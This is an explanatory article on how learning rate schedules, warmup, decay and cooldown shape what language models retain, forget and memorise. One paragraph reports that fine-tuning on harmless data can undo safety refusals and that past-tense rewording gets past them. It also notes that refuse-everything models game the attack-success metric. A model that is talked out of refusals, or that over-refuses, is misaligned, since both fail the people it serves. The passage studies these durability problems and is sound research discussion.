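# How learning rate schedules and annealing phases affect which trained behaviours persist

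## Learning rate schedules and four senses of persistence

A learning rate schedule sets how far the training algorithm moves a neural network's weights at each step of a training run. In a language model, the weights are the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs. Most schedules start the learning rate near zero, raise it quickly to a peak and lower it again towards the end. Engineers have usually chosen schedules for the quality of the model at the end of pretraining. But nearly all language models are trained further after that, and the schedule may also affect how much of the earlier learning survives. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "survives" means.

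A single training step works like this. The model processes a batch of text and assigns a probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. The training algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights roughly the other way:

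$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,u_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of all weights at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $u_t$ is the update that an optimizer such as AdamW or Muon computes from the gradient. Because these optimizers rescale the gradient to keep the size of $u_t$ fairly steady, $\eta_t$ is the main control on how far the weights move.

The learning rate also governs how quickly old updates fade. Most training runs use weight decay (distinct from learning rate decay), which shrinks every weight slightly at each step by multiplying it by $1-\eta_t\lambda$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. An update's direct contribution to the weights therefore fades over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence,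 uses this timescale to set its training recipe. For its 7-billion-parameter model, with a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.06$, the timescale is about 56,000 steps in a run of 1.1 million. The model can still retain what it learned earlier, because later text keeps renewing whatever still helps prediction.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, about 1.9 trillion tokens for this model, and often extends how much text the model can handle at once. The annealing phase is the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate decays. It often uses curated data too, so it is not clearly separated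 from mid-training.

Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. Preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those that score well more probable. The order of these stages varies; the K2 Team, for example, ran reinforcement learning on its flagship model first, in five separate domains, then merged the results and finished with SFT.

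Learning rates in these later stages are much smaller. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili that had a peak rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining, $10^{-5}$ in SFT and $10^{-6}$ in DPO, 500 times below the pretraining peak. The team trained the model on which kinds of request to refuse during DPO, which used a little over 100,000 preference pairs in total for safety, writing and instruction following, after 2.8 trillion tokens of pretraining.

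### The schedules as formulas

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compare four schedules in a common notation. Let $\eta_{\max}$ be the peak rate, $T$ the total number of steps, $T_w$ the number of warmup steps, and $\alpha$ the final rate as a fraction of the peak. All four begin with the same linear warmup:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{t}{T_w}, \qquad t \le T_w$$

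After warmup, linear decay lowers the rate by the same amount at every step:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\max}\left[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{T-t}{T-T_w}\right]$$

Cosine decay falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\max}\left[\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)\right]$$

Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) holds the peak until a step $T_s$ and only then comes down:

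$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases}\eta_{\max} & T_w < t \le T_s\\[4pt] \eta_{\max}\left[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{T-t}{T-T_s}\right] & T_s < t \le T\end{cases}$$

Warmup-stable-only (WSO) is WSD with $\alpha = 1$, so the rate stays at its peak to the last step.

In their main experiments, Yano and colleagues use a peak learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and train for 80,000 steps, with warmup over the first 1,000 steps and, for WSD, decay over the last quarter of the run. With these settings, the formulas give the following rates, in units of $10^{-4}$.

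| Schedule | Final rate, % of peak | Step 500 | Step 40,500 | Step 60,000 | Step 70,000 | Step 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Cosine | 10 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Linear | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Linear | 10 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| WSD | 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0 |
| WSD | 10 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.65 | 0.30 |
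| WSO | 100 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The schedules differ most near the end of training. The sum of the learning rates over the last 10,000 steps, which cover the final eighth of the data, roughly indicates how far that data can move the weights. The sum is 3.0 under WSO, 0.75 under WSD with decay to zero, 0.19 under linear decay to zero and 0.04 under cosine decay to zero. The final eighth can therefore move the weights about 75 times as far under WSO as under cosine by this measure.

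### What recent open models use

Cosine decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate was long the default. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists it for Meta's Llama 2. Many newer models hold the rate constant for most of the run and decay it late, because the decay lowers the final pretraining loss and the constant rate lets engineers decide later when to end pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) all describe using this schedule. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports decay to a tenth of the peak. *GLM-5* (2026) still uses cosine decay, and *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a modified cosine for its 7-billion-parameter model.

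| Report | Peak rate | Path after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, 375B | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ | Constant to the end of pretraining; back to the peak in mid-training, then linear to 10% |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | Constant for most of training, then cosine to 10% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | $2.5\times10^{-4}$ | Constant, then down to 1% over the last 5 of 20 trillion tokens |
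| Li and colleagues, Index-1.9B | $5\times10^{-4}$ | Constant, then down to 1% over 400 billion tokens |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | $2\times10^{-4}$ (AdamW) | Cosine to 10%, then to 5% during context extension |
| *GLM-5* | $2\times10^{-4}$ | Cosine to 20%, then linear to 5% in mid-training |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B | $3\times10^{-4}$ | Cosine to 10%; mid-training restarts at $2.07\times10^{-4}$ and falls to zero |

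None of these is a pure WSO model. K2-Horizon comes closest, since five of its six models end pretraining at the peak rate. But the K2 Team then averages the weights of the last few checkpoints, which it treats as an implicit decay, and explicitly decays the rate in mid-training. Olmo 3's rate falls to $3\times10^{-5}$ in pretraining, then jumps about sevenfold when mid-training begins. A schedule that looks decayed or undecayed in pretraining alone may therefore look quite different over the model's whole training history.

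Developers disagree about whether WSD matches cosine even on the usual measures. The GLM team chose cosine in *GLM-4.5* (2025) because its early WSD models did worse on general knowledge tests. LLM-jp found the opposite: in a proxy run of 500,000 steps, WSD with a long decay beat cosine on loss and downstream tests. In LLM-jp's experiments, the length of the decay mattered much more than whether the rate ended at zero or slightly above, so a different decay length could explain some of the disagreement. Neither comparison covers how later training changes the model.

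### Four things that can persist

Suppose a model processes a particular document at step 10,000 of an 80,000-step run. In the narrowest sense, the document persists if the model still remembers it at the end of the run, before any later stage of training. Researchers can test this by comparing the loss on that document with the loss on similar documents the model never saw, or by giving the model the opening lines and checking whether it reproduces the rest. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper urging researchers to study how training unfolds, notes that data encountered later in training has a larger influence on behaviour. Any schedule with decay complicates this, because later data also arrives when the updates are smaller.

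Retention of a skill through further training is a different matter. A base model that predicts web text well may do it worse after fine-tuning on code. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, track this by measuring the loss on held-out pretraining text again after fine-tuning. The rise is the forgetting:

$$F = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{PT}})$$

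where $\theta_{\text{PT}}$ are the weights after pretraining, $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ the weights after fine-tuning, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}}$ the loss on the old kind of text. One such number can mislead, since a fine-tuning run with a tiny learning rate forgets nothing and learns nothing. Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tune each base model many times, at learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, and plot forgetting against the loss on the new task. The best available trade-offs form the learning-forgetting frontier. For a larger model, of about one billion parameters, they report the drop in benchmark scores instead. Loss on old data picks up small changes but averages over everything, so a narrow skill can disappear almost unnoticed. A benchmark drop is easier to interpret, though it can also come from a change in how the model formats its answers.

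A model can lose a safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, while keeping all its skills. Durability, the retention of a safety behaviour through later training, therefore needs its own test. Evaluators usually measure the attack success rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model complies with, before and after the later training. If fine-tuning on cooking recipes raised this rate from 5% to 40%, the refusals would be fragile even if the model's general knowledge had not changed. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to undo safety training. They also mention models that refuse a question in the present tense but answer it in the past tense. This second failure is not evidence about persistence, because the weights did not change and the refusal had never extended to the past-tense wording.

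The attack success rate also doesn't penalise over-refusal, so a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. When Li and colleagues trained their model towards refusals written by people, it refused more often and lost other abilities, so they switched to refusals the model had produced itself. Comparisons of durability across schedules therefore need to include refusals of harmless requests and general ability.

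The last sense involves no training. Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, and the rounding shifts nearly every weight a little. Watts and colleagues measure tolerance to this as the rise in pretraining loss between the 16-bit model and its 4-bit copy. They also test models by adding random Gaussian noise to the weights, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) does the same with base models. Some of the larger-scale evidence about schedules concerns this sense. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed open models of up to 32 billion parameters through training and found that validation loss and quantization error diverge once the learning rate decays. It is uncertain how far this applies to fine-tuning, because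 rounding errors follow no training objective, whereas fine-tuning consistently pushes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new data. The proposed link between quantization and fine-tuning is sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move.

### Adaptability is something else

Adaptability is how well a model performs on a new task after fine-tuning for it. To measure it, Yano and colleagues fine-tune each base model on the same instruction data at eight learning rates and choose the rate that scores best on an instruction-following test. They then average the score on that test with scores on a truthfulness test and on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Much of the knowledge MMLU tests comes from pretraining, so the average mixes new learning with some retention, but it does not measure how much the model lost during fine-tuning.

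Models that learn a new task equally well can differ in how much of their old behaviour they keep. Watts and colleagues pretrained two models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens each, using a cosine schedule. One used ordinary AdamW and the other used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks weights whose loss stays low under slight perturbation. After both were fine-tuned to the same loss on computer code, loss on the original kind of text had risen by about 0.1 in the SAM model and 0.5 in the AdamW model. If those losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) grew by around 11% in the SAM model and 65% in the AdamW model. A schedule that makes a model more adaptable could therefore leave its old behaviour either better or worse protected.

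The word "plasticity" makes these senses harder to distinguish because papers use it differently. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, use it to mean adaptability, a base model's ability to adapt to later tasks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) is about a decline over time, and examines when small models trained on one language after another become worse at learning the next. *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026), a speech-recognition paper, uses the word in nearly the opposite sense to the first. After finding that fine-tuning on new languages raised the word error rate on English from 11% to over 93%, it describes a pattern of plasticity across a network's layers and aims to preserve that pattern so that the model keeps what it already knows.

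## What high and low learning rates do during pretraining

Schedules raise and then lower the learning rate because the largest useful update size changes during the run. Updates large enough to destabilize a newly initialized model no longer do so a few thousand steps later. Near the end of the run, updates of that same size keep the loss higher than it needs to be.

### Warmup

Suppose the loss along one direction in weight space is a parabola, $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope steepens. One step of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1-\eta h)x$. If $\eta h$ is below 1, the weights approach the minimum smoothly. If it is between 1 and 2, they overshoot the minimum but land closer to it on the other side. If it is above 2, each step lands further away and the loss grows.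 The weights therefore converge at rates below 0.02 when the curvature is 100, but only below 0.005 when it is 400.

In real networks the curvature changes as training goes on. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, measured it in language models of 70 million to 410 million parameters and found that early in training it falls roughly in a straight line with the loss. They model this with the bound

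$$\|\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}(\theta)\| \le H_0 + H_1\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)$$

where the left side is the largest curvature, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest attainable loss, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ are constants. The safe learning rate is roughly the inverse of the right side, so it rises as the loss falls, which amounts to a warmup. To test the idea, they divided the scheduled rate by $\max(1, \mathcal{L}/C)$ for a chosen threshold $C$. With $C=4$, a loss of 10 gives 40% of the peak rate, and the warmup is over once the loss reaches 4. This did about as well as a tuned linear warmup, and both beat no warmup.

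Part of the need for warmup comes from the optimizer. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 5,000 steps. Without warmup, it learned faster at first, then fell behind and never caught up. They found that AdamW's correction to its momentum estimate inflates the first updates, and that early updates are large compared with the small initial weights. Early gradients from different examples also point in much the same direction, so the network's internal representations change too fast. Changing the optimizer to limit these effects directly removed most or all of the need for warmup. This suggests that warmup mainly prevents damage, and that learning slowly at the start has no special benefit of its own.

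It is less clear whether the length of warmup affects the finished model. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, experimented on several kinds of network, including transformers, and concluded that nearly all of warmup's benefit comes from letting the network tolerate a higher peak rate. At a fixed peak, a longer warmup added little. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, partly disagree. They trained language models of 60 million, 100 million and about 350 million parameters for up to 128,000 steps, across 33 combinations of size and peak rate. At low peaks, the best warmup was short and hardly changed with the length of the run. At high peaks, it was much longer than stability required, and the best run at each size used 30,000 to 50,000 warmup steps, or 23% to 39% of training. In one pair of stable runs,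 the one with the longer warmup was still performing worse when both warmups had ended, but later performed better.

This can happen on the parabola. Suppose the peak rate gives $\eta h = 1.95$ in a steep direction. Each step at the peak rate then leaves 95% of the error in that direction, with its sign flipped, while a warmup step at half the peak rate leaves 2.5%. A slow warmup therefore removes error that would persist for a long time at the peak rate, but it slows progress in the other directions.

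The benefit looks smaller once the peak rate is also open to choice. Topollai and Choromanska extended some runs of the 100-million-parameter model to a million steps:

| Peak rate | Loss with 1,000 warmup steps | Loss with long warmup | Length of long warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.338 | about 126,000 steps |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.303 | about 451,000 steps |

A run with a low peak learning rate of 0.0005 and an ordinary warmup of 1,000 steps reached 3.311. The best long-warmup run beat it by only 0.008.

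All these runs held the learning rate constant after warmup, so decay might have removed the difference. But when Topollai and Choromanska added 5,000 steps of decay to zero at various points in shorter runs, the best warmup length stayed the same in 22 of 30 comparisons. Warmup length can therefore affect the finished model as well as the stability of the run, mainly when the peak learning rate is high. They measured this effect in pretraining loss, which is not evidence that a longer warmup makes any particular behaviour last longer.

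### Large early rates and what a network learns

Older research examined which patterns a network learns at different learning rates. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks*, added small, easily memorized patches to photographs. A network that started at a low rate memorized the patches immediately, relied on them too much, and did worse on unaltered photographs. A network that started at a high rate ignored the patches until the rate came down. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues, 2024) found that only a narrow range of starting rates, just above the rate at which training stops converging, gave the best final networks. Those networks relied on a small set of features relevant to the task, while networks that started too low spread their learning across every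 feature at once.

Much of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which typically train on the same pictures many times. Language models train on most of their pretraining text once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize a shortcut early and keep relying on it, and the effect may well be weaker for them.

Recent experiments on language models vary the learning rate but mostly record overall scores. Li and colleagues at Bilibili trained one-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens with peak rates of $2\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$, and the higher peak gave better benchmark scores throughout. This is a good reason to use the higher peak, but it does not show that the two models learned different kinds of things. The model with the higher peak may simply have learned more in the same number of steps.

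### The river valley

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li et al., 2024) gives the most developed account of why high and low rates have different effects. It describes the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Lasting progress comes from moving down the river. Each gradient comes from a random batch of text, so the updates are noisy and keep pushing the weights up the valley sides. A high rate moves the weights downstream faster but also pushes them higher up the sides. When the rate decays, the noise moves the weights less and they settle near the river, so the loss drops sharply.

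A two-dimensional example makes the trade-off concrete. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(100\,x^2 + 0.1\,y^2)$, with $x$ the steep direction and $y$ the gentle one. Each gradient in the steep direction carries random noise with variance $\sigma^2=1$. Like Wen and colleagues, the example leaves out noise along the river. In the steep direction, the variance $v$ of the weights settles where shrinkage and fresh noise balance:

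$$v = (1-\eta h)^2 v + \eta^2\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{excess loss} = \tfrac12 h v = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta h)}$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, $\eta h$ is 1 and the excess loss is 0.005. At 0.001, $\eta h$ is 0.1 and the excess loss is about 0.00026. Progress along the gentle direction is faster at the high rate, because each step removes a fraction $0.1\,\eta$ of the remaining distance. After 1,000 steps, $(1-0.001)^{1000}$, or 37%, of the distance is left at the high rate, and $(1-0.0001)^{1000}$, or 90%, at the low one.

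Suppose the weights start on the river, 0.3 units from the minimum.

| Run | Excess loss, steep direction | Distance left, gentle direction | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps at 0.01 | 0.005 | 37% | 0.0056 |
| 1,000 steps at 0.001 | 0.00026 | 90% | 0.0039 |
| 1,000 steps at 0.01, then 50 at 0.001 | 0.00026 | 37% | 0.0009 |

After 1,000 steps the high-rate run has travelled much further, although it looks worse and its loss is even higher than the 0.0045 it started with. 50 steps at the low rate are enough to reveal this progress. The loss curve of a WSD run typically has the same shape, with a high plateau followed by a sudden fall.

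If training in the example resumes with the rate back at 0.01, a single step restores the whole 0.005 of excess loss, because at $\eta h = 1$ each step replaces the old position in the steep direction with fresh noise. The distance covered along the river remains. This suggests that the improvement from decay lasts only while the rate stays low. It is unclear how much of this carries over to fine-tuning, which uses far lower rates and usually different data, and different data changes the valley itself.

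Wen and colleagues prove a more general version. In their theorem, progress along the river is proportional to the sum of the learning rates, and each steep direction adds about $\eta\sigma^2/2$ to the loss. The exact calculation for a parabola gives about half that when the rate is low, but both estimates grow in proportion to the rate. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent rather than AdamW, a single straight river, and no noise along it. These are strong assumptions, so the theorem is better treated as a description that might fit real training than as a proof about language models.

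They tested this account on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. After training at a constant rate, they took the weights at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss was lower between the two checkpoints than at either one, as it would be if they sat on opposite slopes of a valley. They then went back to 20 billion tokens and decayed the rate over the next 5 billion. On the line between the weights at the start and end of the decay, the loss fell smoothly. Both results match the account's predictions, but each comes from only one line in a space with 124 million dimensions.

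Wen and colleagues also resumed training at the full rate directly from decayed checkpoints, in models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. These runs performed about as well as separate cosine runs tuned for 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, so a short decay did not make the model less suitable for further pretraining. Other researchers had found significant drops in performance when they raised the rate again after a cosine schedule. Wen and colleagues attribute those drops to the cosine schedule itself rather than the increase in the rate.

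Their explanation of where the valley comes from bears more directly on what a model learns. They built a toy language in which each sentence is a city followed by the name of a resident. In some cities nearly everyone has the same name, and in others the names vary widely. For a city where name $j$ has probability $P_j$, the total curvature of that city's loss at the optimum is

$$U = 1-\sum_j P_j^2$$

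If 99% of residents have one name and the rest share another, $U$ is about 0.02. With ten equally common names it is 0.9, about 45 times higher. Predictable continuations therefore lie along the gentle directions and uncertain ones along the steep directions. In this toy language, the model learned the predictable names during the constant-rate phase and improved its predictions for the uncertain ones during the decay phase. Wen and colleagues suggest that the predictable tokens in real text often convey facts, so a model would learn many of its facts at the high rate and refine its probabilities for ambiguous continuations during decay.

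That idea is attractive but still mostly a hypothesis, and it fits awkwardly with the experiment by Li, Wei and Ma, in which the network trained at a high rate learned the easily memorized cue later. Whether a pattern is "easy" seems to depend on how the network represents it as well as on how predictable it is, so neither result supports a general rule about what networks learn at high rates.

Decay does not account for all the visible improvement in a real WSD run either. The MMLU score of Li and colleagues' 1.9-billion-parameter model rose from about 26 to about 33 between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens, while the learning rate and data mixture stayed constant. They could not explain this rise. Scores rose sharply again once decay began.

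### The shape of the cooldown

If decay works by settling the weights, the shape of the decay should matter too. Keeping the rate high for longer lets the weights explore more but leaves them less time to settle. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, measured this trade-off in a 210-million-parameter model. They trained it once at a constant rate for 26,400 steps, then ran the final 6,600 steps with different decay shapes, all ending at zero. For each shape, they repeated this cooldown nine times on the same data in different orders.

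They then averaged the weights of the nine models. Let $m_i$ be the model from the $i$th data order, $\bar m$ the average of the nine, and $m^*$ a better reference model, which they made by averaging runs with much longer cooldowns. The average shortfall against the reference splits into two parts:

$$\frac19\sum_i \mathcal{L}(m_i) - \mathcal{L}(m^*) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\bar m)-\mathcal{L}(m^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac19\sum_i \mathcal{L}(m_i)-\mathcal{L}(\bar m)}_{\text{variance}}$$

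Bias is the error that remains after averaging the runs. Variance is the extra loss from differences between individual runs. The runs differ only in the order of their data, so variance reflects how far that order made them diverge. Decay shapes that keep the learning rate high for longer had low bias and high variance, while shapes that lower it early had high bias and low variance. The two shapes that balanced them best were "sqrt", which falls quickly and then flattens out, and one that drops at once to 70% of the constant rate and then falls in a straight line to zero. The two follow almost the same path, and the straight-line version did slightly better, so the square root formula has no particular advantage.

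The best shape depends on whether the model's weights will be averaged with others. Dremov and colleagues also ran four cooldowns on separate portions of data and averaged the resulting weights, as some developers do with their final models. The high-variance shapes did best in this test, because averaging removes much of the variance and leaves their low bias. Even so, a single longer run on all the data beat every average. Changing AdamW's settings during the cooldown affected the final result about as much as changing the shape did, and a higher $\beta_2$, which makes the optimizer average squared gradients over more steps, helped consistently. The shape also affects how well the finished model fits the last batches it saw, which concerns memory more than overall loss.

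### How far the rate should fall

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, make the strongest case for lowering the learning rate to zero. They trained hundreds of models with 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters and compared schedules after tuning the peak rate separately for each. This matters because a schedule that ends at zero can use a higher peak. For models with 610 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, the best validation losses were as follows.

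| Schedule | Best peak rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $5.1\times10^{-4}$ | 2.711 |
| Inverse square root | $1.0\times10^{-3}$ | 2.665 |
| Linear to 10% of peak | $2.0\times10^{-3}$ | 2.591 |
| Cosine to 10% of peak | $2.0\times10^{-3}$ | 2.590 |
| Cosine to zero | $4.0\times10^{-3}$ | 2.574 |
| Linear to zero | $4.0\times10^{-3}$ | 2.571 |

The advantage of decaying the learning rate to zero, rather than to 10% of its peak, grew with the amount of data. On the smallest models, decay to zero was worse at every peak rate tested with 2 tokens per parameter, but 1.6% better with 200, comparing the best run of each. A 610-million-parameter model with decay to zero reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter than its counterpart with decay to 10% did after 200, using 60% less compute.

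To explain this, Bergsma and colleagues treat the weights that AdamW produces as a weighted average of all past updates. The weight on the update from step $i$, in the model at step $t$, is

$$c_{t,i} = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is again the strength of weight decay. A constant rate puts most of the weight on recent updates, and the model inherits their noise. Lowering the rate towards the end spreads the weight over more updates, so more of the noise cancels. At very small amounts of data, noise is not yet the main problem: the model still needs to get away from its random starting point, and cutting the rate slows it down. If the rate falls too fast, the last updates barely count, which would explain why cosine to zero is slightly worse than linear to zero.

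Averaging is only part of the explanation. In a longer comparison at 80 tokens per parameter, decay to 10% spread its weight over past updates more evenly than WSD, yet WSD reached a lower loss. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that letting the learning rate approach zero has a separate benefit, provided the model has explored enough first. The river valley picture would explain this, since a floor of 10% leaves a tenth of the bouncing in place.

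Li and colleagues at Bilibili trained a model of 0.1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens with cosine, linear and WSD schedules. The three runs ended with essentially the same validation loss and similar benchmark scores, and the team concluded that the schedule alone matters little by the end of training. This seems to contradict the findings above, but all three schedules ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate, and the main gain that Bergsma and colleagues report comes from ending lower. When Bergsma and colleagues also ended at 10% of the peak, their cosine and linear runs differed by only 0.001. The Bilibili model was trained on about 10,000 tokens per parameter, and decay to zero ought to help most in runs like this, so a fourth run ending at zero would have been very informative.

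One disagreement remains. Bergsma and colleagues found that linear decay to zero beat the best WSD run by 0.84%, although that run also ended at zero. Dremov and colleagues' findings on cooldown shape and optimizer settings suggest that better tuning might close some of this gap. LLM-jp's results depended more on the length of the decay than on its exact endpoint, so the case for decaying to exactly zero is weaker than the case for going well below 10%. Li and colleagues themselves decayed their released model to 1%.

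Decay to 10% may have remained the default for so long because engineers often compare schedules in short trial runs, where decay to zero does badly, or at a peak learning rate tuned for a different schedule. Bergsma and colleagues nearly made the second mistake. In one codebase, decay to 10% beat decay to zero at the default peak, and a higher peak made training diverge. Decay to zero did better only after they switched to more precise arithmetic, which let them raise the peak safely.

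Whether the learning rate decays affects pretraining loss much more than the shape of the decay or its final value. In the 610-million-parameter comparison, switching from cosine to linear decay to zero changed the loss by 0.003, and lowering the final rate from 10% of the peak to zero changed it by 0.02. Omitting decay raised the loss by 0.14, even with the peak rate tuned for a constant schedule. A model trained without decay therefore starts fine-tuning with a clearly higher pretraining loss, and any advantage it has in later training must outweigh that.

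## Which training examples the finished model remembers

Pretraining loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so two models with the same loss can remember quite different documents. With a high learning rate, each batch changes the weights more, but later batches can also overwrite more of what the model learned before.

### Immediate and lasting memory

A model may predict a passage well because it trained on it, or simply because the passage is easy. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, separate the two by defining memorization as a causal effect. If the model trains on an example $x$ at step $g$, its memorization of $x$ at a later step $c$ is

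$$\tau_{x,c} = Y_c(x;g) - Y_c(x;\infty)$$

where $Y_c(x;g)$ is the log probability that the model gives to $x$ at step $c$, and $Y_c(x;\infty)$ is what it would have given if $x$ had never been in the training data. At $c=g$ this is the immediate effect of seeing the example. At the last step of training it is what remains, which Lesci and colleagues call residual memorization.

Nobody can observe the second term directly, because the model did train on $x$. Lesci and colleagues therefore estimate it for groups of examples, using held-out text as the comparison. Suppose the loss on a batch falls by 0.10 between the checkpoint just before the model trains on it and the final checkpoint. If the loss on held-out text falls by 0.07 over the same period, the estimated memorization is 0.03.

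Many studies use a stricter test called extractability, which is whether the model can reproduce a training passage exactly when given its opening. Often the model is given the first 32 tokens and must produce the next 32. This test is closer to the concerns of copyright and privacy, but it misses weaker traces of training. It also assumes that the model could not have produced the passage without training on it, which is reasonable for a long, unusual string but much less so for a stock phrase.

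### AdamW as a moving average

The formula that Bergsma and colleagues used to explain the benefit of decay also gives a first guess about which examples last. With $a_t = \eta_t\lambda$, the learning rate times the strength of weight decay, and $u_t$ the optimizer's update, each AdamW step is

$$\theta_t = (1-a_t)\,\theta_{t-1} + a_t x_t, \qquad x_t = -\frac{u_t}{\lambda}$$

which is a moving average: the new weights are a mixture of the old weights and the latest term. Each later step $s$ multiplies the share of $x_t$ by $1-a_s$, so update $t$ ends with the weight $a_t\prod_{s>t}(1-a_s)$. A high rate at step $t$ raises this weight, and high rates at later steps lower it. For a run of 1,000 steps with a peak $a_t$ of 0.01 and no warmup, the formula gives the following weights.

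| Schedule | Last update | Update at step 500 | Largest weight | Total weight of the last 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.010 | 0.00007 | 0.010, at step 1,000 | 63% |
| WSD, to zero over the last 200 steps | 0 | 0.00018 | 0.0043, at step 859 | 22% |
| Linear to 10% of peak | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0019, at step 778 | 13% |
| Linear to zero | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0019, at step 684 | 5% |

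Under a constant learning rate, an update's weight in the finished model falls by 1% with each step back from the end of training. Under linear decay to zero, the weight peaks partway through training, because many later steps at high rates shrink the earliest updates and the last updates are made at rates too low to count for much.

These coefficients show how much each update counts in the final parameters, but they don't measure how well the model remembers the batch that produced it. The training algorithm computes each update for the parameters at that step, and the update may do little for its own batch once the rest of the network has changed. The formula also treats the updates as fixed inputs, although what the model learns early on affects every later gradient.

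### Re-evaluation curves

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measure retention directly. They take the finished weights $\theta_T$, return to the training batches $\mathcal{B}_t$ in their original order, and compute the loss on each one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{re}(t) = \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{B}_t;\theta_T)$$

The batches are random samples from one mixture of text, so any slope that remains in the curve after some smoothing comes from when the model saw each batch. Batches that the model has forgotten have about the same loss as unseen text, and a dip in the curve marks batches that it still remembers. The curves, about 600 in total, cover models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

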